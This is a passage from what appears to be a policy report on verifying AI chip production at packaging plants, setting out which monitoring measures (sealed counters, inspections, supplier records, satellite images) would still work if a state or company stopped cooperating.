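A similar gap would be more damaging at a packaging plant in one respect, because a working bonder keeps adding to the stock of AI chips, whereas a store of uranium does not grow by itself. Seals on idle bonders would help show afterwards whether anyone had used them, but seals cannot measure the output of machines that were already running.

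The table shows which measures would survive if a state stopped cooperating.

| Measure | If the state refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Signed data from sealed devices | End when the state disconnects or removes the devices |
| Inspections and checks of seals | End when the state refuses entry |
| Power and materials records inside the country | Usually unavailable |
| Foreign toolmakers' records | Remain available, but become outdated if service and deliveries stop |
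| Foreign suppliers' and customs records | Remain available, but miss domestic suppliers and smuggling |
| Satellite images | Remain available, but may not distinguish a packaging line from other light industry |

The remaining measures can suggest that a secret line exists, but they give little information about how much it produces. They also depend on foreign toolmakers and suppliers, so they would become less useful as a country learned to build its own bonders.

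A company might also cheat without its government's knowledge. Sealed counters and inspections should work much better then, because the government can order the company to accept them and punish it for removing the counters. The IAEA's assumption that the state is helping the operator would be too pessimistic here, but a monitor could not know in advance whether the government was involved.

If a state later withdrew, its years of signed reports would still show how many bonders it had declared, where they were and how fast they worked. The monitor could use these reports to estimate how many chips the state might make after withdrawing, and could use foreign delivery records to help determine whether it was adding machines.
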